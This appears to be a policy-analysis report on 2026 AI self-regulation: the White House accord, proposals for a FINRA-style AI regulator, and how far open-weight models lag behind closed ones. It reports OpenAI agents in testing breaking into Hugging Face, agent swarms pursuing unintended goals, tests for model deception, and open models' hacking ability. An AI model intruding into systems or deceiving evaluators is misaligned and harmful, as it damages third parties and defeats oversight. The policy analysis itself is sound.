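Competitors responded to one another in September. On September 12 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked the industry to make its models more capable at a slower rate. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, the danger from swarms of agents that pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He proposed permanent access to developers for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the leading companies, and cooperation between democratic and authoritarian governments.

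Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction of the essay and pointed to his own July proposal for a standards body.

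Altman's pledge is the best example of peer pressure among AI developers so far, since one company publicly raised its standard and its main rival followed. The pledge is also useful because evaluators working inside a developer every day could notice things that a scheduled test would miss, as the engineers who stood ordinary shifts at Peach Bottom did. But those engineers had to go to the NRC to get results. An evaluator inside OpenAI would need permission to take a complaint outside the company, and someone with the power to act on it.

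It is also unclear who would do the work. Commentators on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed METR's "monopoly on trust" as an evaluator and the federal testing center's small budget, and doubted that any arrangement would last without legislation. If one small nonprofit evaluates every developer, its results will be easy to compare, but it will depend on the same few companies for access.

AI firms can drop their safety promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it removed a pledge to stop developing models if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Seven months later, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down.

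The two decisions are less contradictory than they look. Anthropic withdrew a promise that would have been very burdensome to keep alone, and later proposed that everyone slow down together. Letting evaluators in is a far smaller burden than pausing, so one company can do it first. A less generous reading is that the February pledge lasted only until it might have become a burden, in which case the September pledges could be dropped too.

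Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected coordination. He argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and that each company should be responsible for its own products' safety. This is a serious argument if customers punish unsafe companies, but it leaves out the harm a careless developer can do to people and companies that aren't its customers, such as Hugging Face. Zuckerberg apparently suffered no consequences for refusing. INPO's chief executives could embarrass a laggard because all of them belonged to the institute and had accepted its standards, whereas Meta had never accepted Amodei's standards.

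### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Five of the companies develop frontier models, and Nvidia is their main chip supplier. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Amazon's founder and the chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

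Each signatory committed itself to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all the others and makes sure management acts on them.

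If an agent logs in to a customer's server without permission and the monitoring software misses it, the internal team should find the gap. If the team doesn't, the auditor should, and the board committee should then insist on a repair. The accord improves on INPO's arrangement at Peach Bottom in one respect, because an outside examiner reports to directors from the beginning. INPO's first recorded contact with directors in that case came after the plant had closed.

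The weakness is that the company designs or pays for every layer, and nothing found at any layer has to be reported to the government, the public or another developer. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That is close to the position of Zuckerberg, who welcomed the accord. INPO's founders started from the opposite idea, that each company had to care how the others ran their plants.

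The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with modest controls that work perfectly could therefore do better in an audit than one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail. The chemical industry's auditors had a similar job, with no measurable effect on emissions or accidents.

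The companies also have no common auditor and no agreed method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor could approve controls it had helped a company design. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the gap.

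Nobody can enforce the accord in court. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised or had committed to it before. The text leaves open the possibility of its steps becoming law, but on the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Companies therefore had little reason to expect that breaking their promises would lead to a law.

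The voluntary commitments that AI companies began signing with President Biden in 2023 give some idea of how long such promises last. They included security testing before release and more sharing of information. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, a reporter asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep the commitments. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. By then the companies had made real progress on testing and cybersecurity, though nobody could tell how much they would have made without the commitments. Declining to comment doesn't mean a company abandoned its promises, but neither the White House nor the companies had a body responsible for checking whether they were kept.

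### The deadlines set in December

On December 3 the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, gives these terms:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls on models that enter systems unexpectedly |
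| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

This was an improvement on September because dates make it easier to see when a company breaks its promise. But the order is odd. The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor hired in December may help write the standards it will later apply. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one set for all six companies or a separate set for each. If each company writes its own, the auditors' reports will not be comparable.

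The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls, according to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian account of the White House statement. This gives the Forum its first task with a deadline. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but are not on the Forum's 2025 membership list, while Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. As of December 4, none of the deadlines had passed, so there was no evidence yet on whether the companies would meet them.

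### Other agreements, and who is in them

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a stronger body than the Forum. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the companies had not settled its enforcement powers when Stan (2026) reported the plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

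Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a body with federal backing. A draft White House order for one stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly objected, according to Li Jia, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. It did not say what would happen if self-regulation failed, so the threat of government intervention, known as the "shadow of hierarchy", was weak.

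Ten AI companies and six governments have also endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these commitments.

| Arrangement | Companies | If a company breaks its promise |
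|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (as of June 2025) | No fine or public grade |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | No legal penalty |
| Paris call | Ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, but not Google or Meta | Unclear |
| Planned standards authority | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Undecided |

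Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in all four rows. Meta will sign an agreement that leaves each company in charge of its own safety, but it is not part of the plan for common standards. A company that dislikes one arrangement can point to its membership in another, and the public will struggle to tell which promises are demanding.

### Compared with INPO's first year

The AI companies have so far moved about as quickly as the nuclear industry did after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO was formally founded nearly nine months after the accident. The six AI companies signed the accord less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in, and if the standards authority opens by early 2027, as planned, it will have taken about as long as INPO. INPO's members did not agree on uniform performance indicators until 1985, so it would be unreasonable to expect AI companies to have them already.

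Early on, every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, and one government agency licensed them all. INPO's teams had evaluated the Peach Bottom plant four times by the end of 1984. AI developers have nothing like these visits. Musk suggested in September that competing companies test one another's models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's already released models in the summer of 2025 and published their findings. That exercise was valuable, but it examined finished models from outside, whereas INPO's teams look at how an organization works.

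Peer evaluation would not need many people. Visiting five developers every three months would take 20 visits a year, compared with about 33 site visits a year under INPO's two-year cycle in 2011. The difficulty is that visitors might learn commercially valuable information. An engineer from one utility gained no customers by seeing how another ran its control room, but a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI could learn how OpenAI's next model works, which is valuable to Google and could worry antitrust lawyers. Lending staff to a common body for long periods, with a wait before they return to their employers, would reduce the problem but make the job less attractive to good engineers.

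The companies' auditors could not easily replace INPO's grades, because each auditor will report to one company's directors, who will have no way of knowing whether their company is the best or worst of the six. The chief executives have agreed to meet regularly and could use those meetings for a private ranking like the one INPO presents every year. For that, they would need a single body to judge all six companies by the same criteria. The planned authority might do this for its three founders. Until then, a chief executive who hears that his company's controls are poor can reply that another auditor would have been more lenient.

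Frontier AI firms are furthest from being able to discipline a company by excluding it. A utility that lost its INPO membership would risk losing its compulsory insurance. No insurer, cloud provider or regulator makes membership in the Forum a condition of business, and nothing similar is attached to the accord. Li Jia reports that Meta and many developers of open models will probably be outside the planned authority's first round of evaluations, so the authority could not use exclusion against some of the companies its founders most want to influence.

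## The 2026 proposals for a FINRA for AI

OpenAI traces the standards authority it is planning with Google and Anthropic to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis proposed a more ambitious body, which the federal government would oversee and which could eventually keep a model off the American market. Three other plans for an AI regulator modeled on FINRA came from Mark Thomas, Google, and officials working with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent between April and July 2026.

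The government's conduct in June made AI companies more interested in such a regulator. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). To avoid a similar freeze, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. Because the government could already stop a release, written rules looked better to developers than they would have a year earlier.

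### The four plans

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published his first article in April. He wanted Congress to require every frontier developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, and to create an agency that would recognize the Forum as the industry's regulator and supervise it. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk must submit further test results before releasing it. If the developer releases it without them, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency can sue if the Forum does nothing.

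Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, or FARO. At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework, hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed the framework, and attest to FARO before each major release that it had done so. Common standards would come later. The auditors would work from a fixed set of documents, developers could respond to the findings before the report became final, and FARO would receive the reports in confidence. Google describes the organizations FARO is modeled on, such as FINRA, as bodies that write and enforce binding rules, but Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary" in the company's announcement, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

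FARO's early phase would be weaker than Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, because Google's proposal does not provide for anyone to approve a developer's framework. A company could therefore pass its audit by promising little.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body focused on testing. It would choose the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models, and test those models for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. Developers would start by sharing models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. There is no minimum, so a developer could share a model only a day before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the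 United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The Bessent plan is known only from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported on July 17 that Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. President Trump had not yet seen it. According to the report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the plan was meant to satisfy both AI companies and Wall Street firms worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, and would let both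 industries help set the standards. No other plan gives the companies that AI might harm a formal role in writing the rules.

| | Thomas (July version) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations | The same threshold at first, then a test of dangerous abilities | Models that reach benchmark scores set by the body | Leading AI models, with no definition reported |
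| Funding | Levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| Board | Independent majority | Independent and industry directors, in unstated proportions | Independent majority | Not reported |
| Supervising agency | A new agency inside the Commerce Department | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | Federal government, agency not named | SEC |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory by law, with a voluntary version until then | Mixed, with voluntary audits at first | Voluntary, then mandatory | Undecided |
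| Power to block a release | Yes | Not at first | Yes, once the tests are mandatory | Undecided |

Hassabis's proposal drew unusually broad support. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has generally opposed regulating technology but thought such a body would be better than direct government regulation. Sacks, Altman and Musk could all favor a voluntary testing body because the difficult decisions, about who could block a release and when testing would become compulsory, had yet to be made.

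### Thomas's design

Thomas's second article, published on July 30, is the only one of the four plans detailed enough to test against the older cases. His first, in April, proposed a board seat for each member company, funding from developers' fees and an entirely new agency to supervise the body. By July he preferred elected seats, a levy on computing power and an agency built out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center.

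Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Thomas wants them to have judgment and political skill and to be used to confronting management, more like activist investors than academics. He does not think they need to be eminent scientists. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

Thomas argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, any supervising agency will follow the politics of the White House. He therefore looks to the private board for independence, because the president cannot dismiss it. But the agency would still approve the budget and could veto new governors, so a hostile administration could pressure the board without firing anyone.

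The process for choosing governors is harder to defend. A committee with an independent majority would nominate candidates, and each would need the support of most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independent ones. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three industry governors could block any candidate. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, and this rule would probably produce them. But it would also let AI companies screen the people meant to oversee them, and over several terms the board might fill up with people who had never clashed with a developer.

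Thomas cites FINRA's board as a precedent for an independent majority. But Bureaucracy Times, a small website about federal agencies, reports in *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) that FINRA has asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. If the report is right, that is a reason to write the balance between independent and industry members of an AI board into the statute, so that the AI body and the agency overseeing it cannot change that balance on their own.

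Thomas expects an industry body to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. To keep it working, the agency could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline. If the body missed the deadline or sent an inadequate draft, the agency could write the rule itself. This combines FERC's power to order a standard from NERC with the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules. The agency would have to stay within subjects listed in the law, take public comments and give reasons. A court could review disputes.

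The agency's threat to write the rule itself would not weaken once the industry had acted, unlike the threats of legislation that Héritier and Eckert studied. But the threat would work only if the agency used its powers, which FERC was slow to do on winter preparation, and had staff who could write a technical rule.

**The levy on computing power.** Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power and let them pass the cost on to customers. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate so that neither the industry nor Congress could underfund the body. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.25 percent would raise a budget of $500 million. A developer that bought $20 billion of computing would contribute $50 million, or a tenth of the budget, whereas each of five developers paying equal dues would contribute a fifth. A developer's threat to withhold money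 would therefore be weaker, and a levy required by law would be harder to withhold. Google, Meta and xAI run many of their own data centers, so the law would also have to charge them for the computing they supply to themselves.

**Licensed safety officers.** Each developer would name safety officers, who would form a committee that reports directly to the body's board, as technical experts from the power industry do at NERC. The body could also require officers to hold a license to approve safety evaluations. Officers would then risk losing their license, and so their career, if they signed a false evaluation, but would keep the license if they were fired for refusing to sign one.

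Licensing individuals is a sensible idea with a practical limit. A licensed actuary can choose among hundreds of employers, but Thomas expects the AI body to have about a dozen members, and a developer may not want to hire someone who stopped a rival's release. A license also does not guarantee attention, since the operators who slept on shift at Peach Bottom held federal licenses.

**Enforcement.** One group of staff would design the tests and another would examine the developers, including how they choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models that a developer uses only internally would also have to pass. This is a strength, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in testing. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. The body would handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would concentrate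 on suspending models already on the market and on large fines. In his April example, Thomas had given the Forum both of those heavier powers.

He expects companies to support enforcement because each will want its rivals inspected. Sometimes they will, but the Nasdaq dealers were also rivals, and their regulator did little about a pricing convention that profited all of them.

### Objections and replies

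Kahn asked in July whether FINRA was a good model. He cited Senator Elizabeth Warren, who accuses it of favoring the firms that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who said some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. He concluded that FINRA might not be the best model but could be the closest thing to AI regulation that this administration would accept.

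Thomas responds to the concern about capture by arguing that the companies already shape policy through lobbying that nobody can see, and that a formal body would make this process public. He adds that a dozen developers are easier to watch than 3,000 brokers, among whom a fraudster like Madoff could hide. This argument works for hidden fraud, but less well for cases in which a regulator knows what its largest members are doing and leaves them alone, as NASD did with the Nasdaq dealers. Having few members makes such cases more likely, which Thomas partly concedes when he asks for strong independent governors and whistleblower protection.

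In a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They would separate three jobs: money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", industry money would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would run the tests. They suggest combining the security expertise of a research organization like RAND with the expertise of a civil rights group like the Center for Democracy & Technology.

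The comparison with credit ratings fits Google's plan better than Thomas's. A bond issuer that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. A developer could do the same under Google's plan, which would let each developer choose and pay its own auditors, but not under Thomas's, which has a single compulsory body. The Council's paper also leaves open where the neutral funding would come from. Congress is the obvious source, but Thomas proposed his levy partly because he does not trust Congress to keep paying.

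The proposals also raise some concerns that have no parallel at FINRA. A body that sees every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and its findings might be secrets that a hostile government could use. The proposals call for a small group with security clearances to pass intelligence to the test designers, and for separate levels of disclosure for ratings, company findings and classified details. These arrangements would be settled before the first classified finding. The proposals would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission sees only what the company allows.

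Their advice on measurement is less convincing. They argue that a test score describes a model on one day, so the body should certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than its test scores. But certifying processes had no detectable effect in the chemical industry, so an AI body would need to check what the monitoring finds as well as whether the developer does it.

The critics also question the proposed regulator's scope. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The regulator Google proposes would cover cyberattacks and weapons, while jobs, privacy and children's safety would fall under other laws. Nguyen and her colleagues make a related point about public trust and want protected funding for tests of effects on people's rights. A narrow remit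 is still easier to defend in practice, because a body that judged privacy, employment and biological weapons would need experts in all three from the start.

Others doubt that a voluntary scheme will ever become compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who heads the safety nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn he understood the practical reasons for starting that way but wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the rules mandatory. Hassabis's condition for making them mandatory is that the tests prove "effective and robust", but he gives no date and does not say who would decide whether the tests meet it. Developers that did not want a test to become law could therefore delay the change by continuing to find things to improve.

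#### Which agency would supervise it

The SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising private regulators. Congress has given FERC and the FTC similar roles, so Kahn overstates the case when reporting that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to do this. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This weakness matters more in AI than in finance, because an agency that cannot evaluate a rule or a blocked release can only approve what the private body sends it.

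CAISI has the technical knowledge but would be an unstable base for the supervisor. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had dropped its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn. If that becomes the rule, the supervisor will have trouble hiring the people who know most about frontier models.

The Cato Institute proposes several specialized private bodies instead of a single supervisor. Each would be under an agency that already has expertise in its field. One for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing. The private bodies would research, test and audit, but a federal agency would either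 make any decision to punish a developer or suspend a release, or promptly review it before it took effect.

That division of powers would also remove much of the constitutional risk. Dividing oversight by subject is less attractive, because the same general-purpose model can write malicious software and answer questions about viruses. Its developer would need approval from two or more bodies, which could give conflicting instructions about the same safeguard. Cato recognizes a different danger, that developers would seek out the most lenient body, and relies on the federal minimum to prevent it.

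#### A direct regulator

Dario Amodei's June essay instead looked to the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supervises aviation, according to SiliconANGLE, and Axios describes his proposed agency as having the power to block unsafe models. The FAA certifies an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, and it can ground the aircraft afterwards. Under such an agency, a public official would decide whether to stop a release, so nobody could object that a private body was using government power. Competitors would not vote on the rules. Peach Bottom closed only when the NRC ordered it to, which also supports giving a government agency this power.

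Thomas's main reply is that Congress has never given an ordinary agency an SRO's freedom over pay, funding and procedure. The accounting board that regulates auditors weakens this reply because it has much of that freedom and is effectively a government body. The events of June support Thomas's case more strongly. The government blocked Anthropic's models with an improvised order, then reversed itself after private talks. A president with direct control over releases could favor some companies over others, and an independent testing body would at least put its findings on record before the decision.

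Despite their different labels, Thomas's July design and Amodei's proposal differ mainly over whether an industry-funded body or the government writes the first draft of the rules. Thomas's design leaves most suspensions of released models to the agency, and Amodei's agency would still need outside experts to run many of its tests.

### Where the proposals stand

By early December 2026, Congress had not created an AI regulator. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release, or a way to shut down a dangerous system, but none had become law, according to a summary by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. The best known is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. They had released a draft of a Great American AI Act in the same week of June that OpenAI published its own plan for federal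 regulation (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. They won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and in one exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would reportedly expand incident reporting, require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. None of the reported changes would set up an industry regulator.

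The last change threatens the bargain Thomas described in April. He expected industry to accept binding rules in return for a single national law replacing the states' laws, and safety advocates to accept that replacement in return for the rules. If strict state laws survive, industry gets less from the deal. Democrats will also lack the 60 senators needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so any law creating a regulator will need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature.

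Some Democrats want much more than an SRO. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to hold a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and requiring federal approval of high-risk systems before release. She modeled the plan on the licensing of national banks. It is an outline and not yet a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

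The administration has neither adopted the Bessent plan nor publicly abandoned it. A draft order backing a standards body stalled in the autumn, and the voluntary accord of September followed. On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to advise on AI policy. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, and Bessent is a member of the Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton may let the industry set up an SRO for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman and one of the Force's vice chairs, is suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together.

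The Force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton's public remarks have focused on incidents. In October he said that people want to know the government is "the cop on the beat" and that the Force was considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Compulsory reports would not require an SRO, but they would give any later regulator records from every developer to start from.

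State laws are the only binding US rules written specifically for frontier developers, and so far they require little auditing. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but Tam does not list outside audits among its requirements. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut has passed narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Illinois will be the first of the four to require a yearly independent audit, beginning in 2028. Google wants the federal government, rather than the states, to lead on national security risks. If Congress adopted Google's plan in place of the Illinois law, the audit could become voluntary.

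## Firms an AI safety body could not reach

Meta is not part of the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, but Congress could make it join one. Other outsiders would be harder to bring in, and a measure that works on one group may have no effect on another.

A domestic frontier developer that declines to join is the simplest case. Congress can make membership a condition of doing business, as it did for brokers in 1983. Until it does, the developer can keep operating without joining, as the offshore operator Cox kept drilling while staying out of the Center for Offshore Safety.

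A new entrant below the threshold is subject to American law but not yet to the body's rules. Thomas and Google would both start with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, an xAI model, took 5 × 10^26. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24, about one eighty-sixth as much, yet scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, but Kimi K2.5 would stay under the threshold even if its true figure were ten times higher. The rules would therefore not cover an American startup that matched Moonshot's efficiency. Thomas would let the agency designate companies individually, but only those plainly set up to evade the rules, which an efficient startup might not be. The agency would later replace the threshold with a test of capability, but somebody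 would then have to test models from companies that are not yet members.

A foreign developer can serve American customers from abroad. Thomas would require foreign companies to follow the body's rules without voting on them, as they do when they list shares on American exchanges. The companies' staff could not get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and he doubts that Congress would let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market.

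The largest group is people who run or alter open-weight models. Many are ordinary businesses. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, and the coding tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. Attackers use open models too. Researchers found that an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

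### How far behind the outsiders are

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. On its index the gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the lag looks longer when measured by OpenAI's progress alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. It gave both the same tasks, paired each open model with the closed model that did about as well, and counted the months between their releases. Its study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in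 June 2026, matched a four-month-old Anthropic model on 70 short tasks and one almost seven months old on a simulated attack against a corporate network.

A gap measured in months can hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps UK AISI had seen, and UK AISI does not assume that open models will follow as quickly. In July, UK AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing center, tested Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, while the strongest American models completed 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tests of writing attack code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. But it completed the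 whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

Later figures are mixed. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat the leading American models on one hacking benchmark, according to Axios, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind on cyber tasks overall. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, argues that public benchmarks understate the general gap by almost half. It also notes that testers often run open models through outside hosts that may degrade them, which would exaggerate the gap. Four to seven months is a reasonable working range, though it is more likely to be too short than too long.

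### What holding back buys

If the members of an AI safety body agree to delay releasing a model with a dangerous hacking ability, the public gets that ability when the members release the model or when outsiders publish an equally capable one, whichever comes first.

| Members wait | If outsiders are 4 months behind | If outsiders are 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month of delay | 1 month of delay |
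| 6 months | 4 months of delay, then 2 months when only outsiders offer it | 6 months of delay |
| 12 months | 4 months of delay, then 8 months when only outsiders offer it | 7 months of delay, then 5 months when only outsiders offer it |

Members that wait longer than the gap lose customers and do little more to prevent misuse. Hassabis proposed a review of up to 30 days, which is much shorter than even the lowest estimate of the gap, so the existence of outsiders is a poor argument against it. To hold models back for longer, members would need to know the current gap. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, once recommended that the government keep measuring the difference between open and closed models and act when the risks passed set thresholds.

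The table assumes that outsiders make progress on their own, but some of them learn from members' models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude. Outsiders cannot distill a model that its developer withholds, so withholding models may lengthen members' lead. But if members also stopped developing new models, outsiders could catch up and then pass them, and the body's rules would no longer cover the most capable models.

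UK AISI calls the gap preparation time, because defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses and fix them before others have the same tools. This helps only if the fixes reach users. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Four months may be enough for a browser that updates itself but far too short for a hospital with old equipment. UK AISI also warns that its figures do not measure other abilities. Delay helps less against a biological weapon, because there may be no software to patch.

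### Why a model is harder to control than a power plant

The older industry bodies could always find the firms outside them. A nuclear plant has a fixed site and a license, and its owner can't move it abroad, so the NRC could close Peach Bottom with one order. A transmission line crosses neighboring utilities' territory or connects to their equipment, so they notice the effects when it fails.

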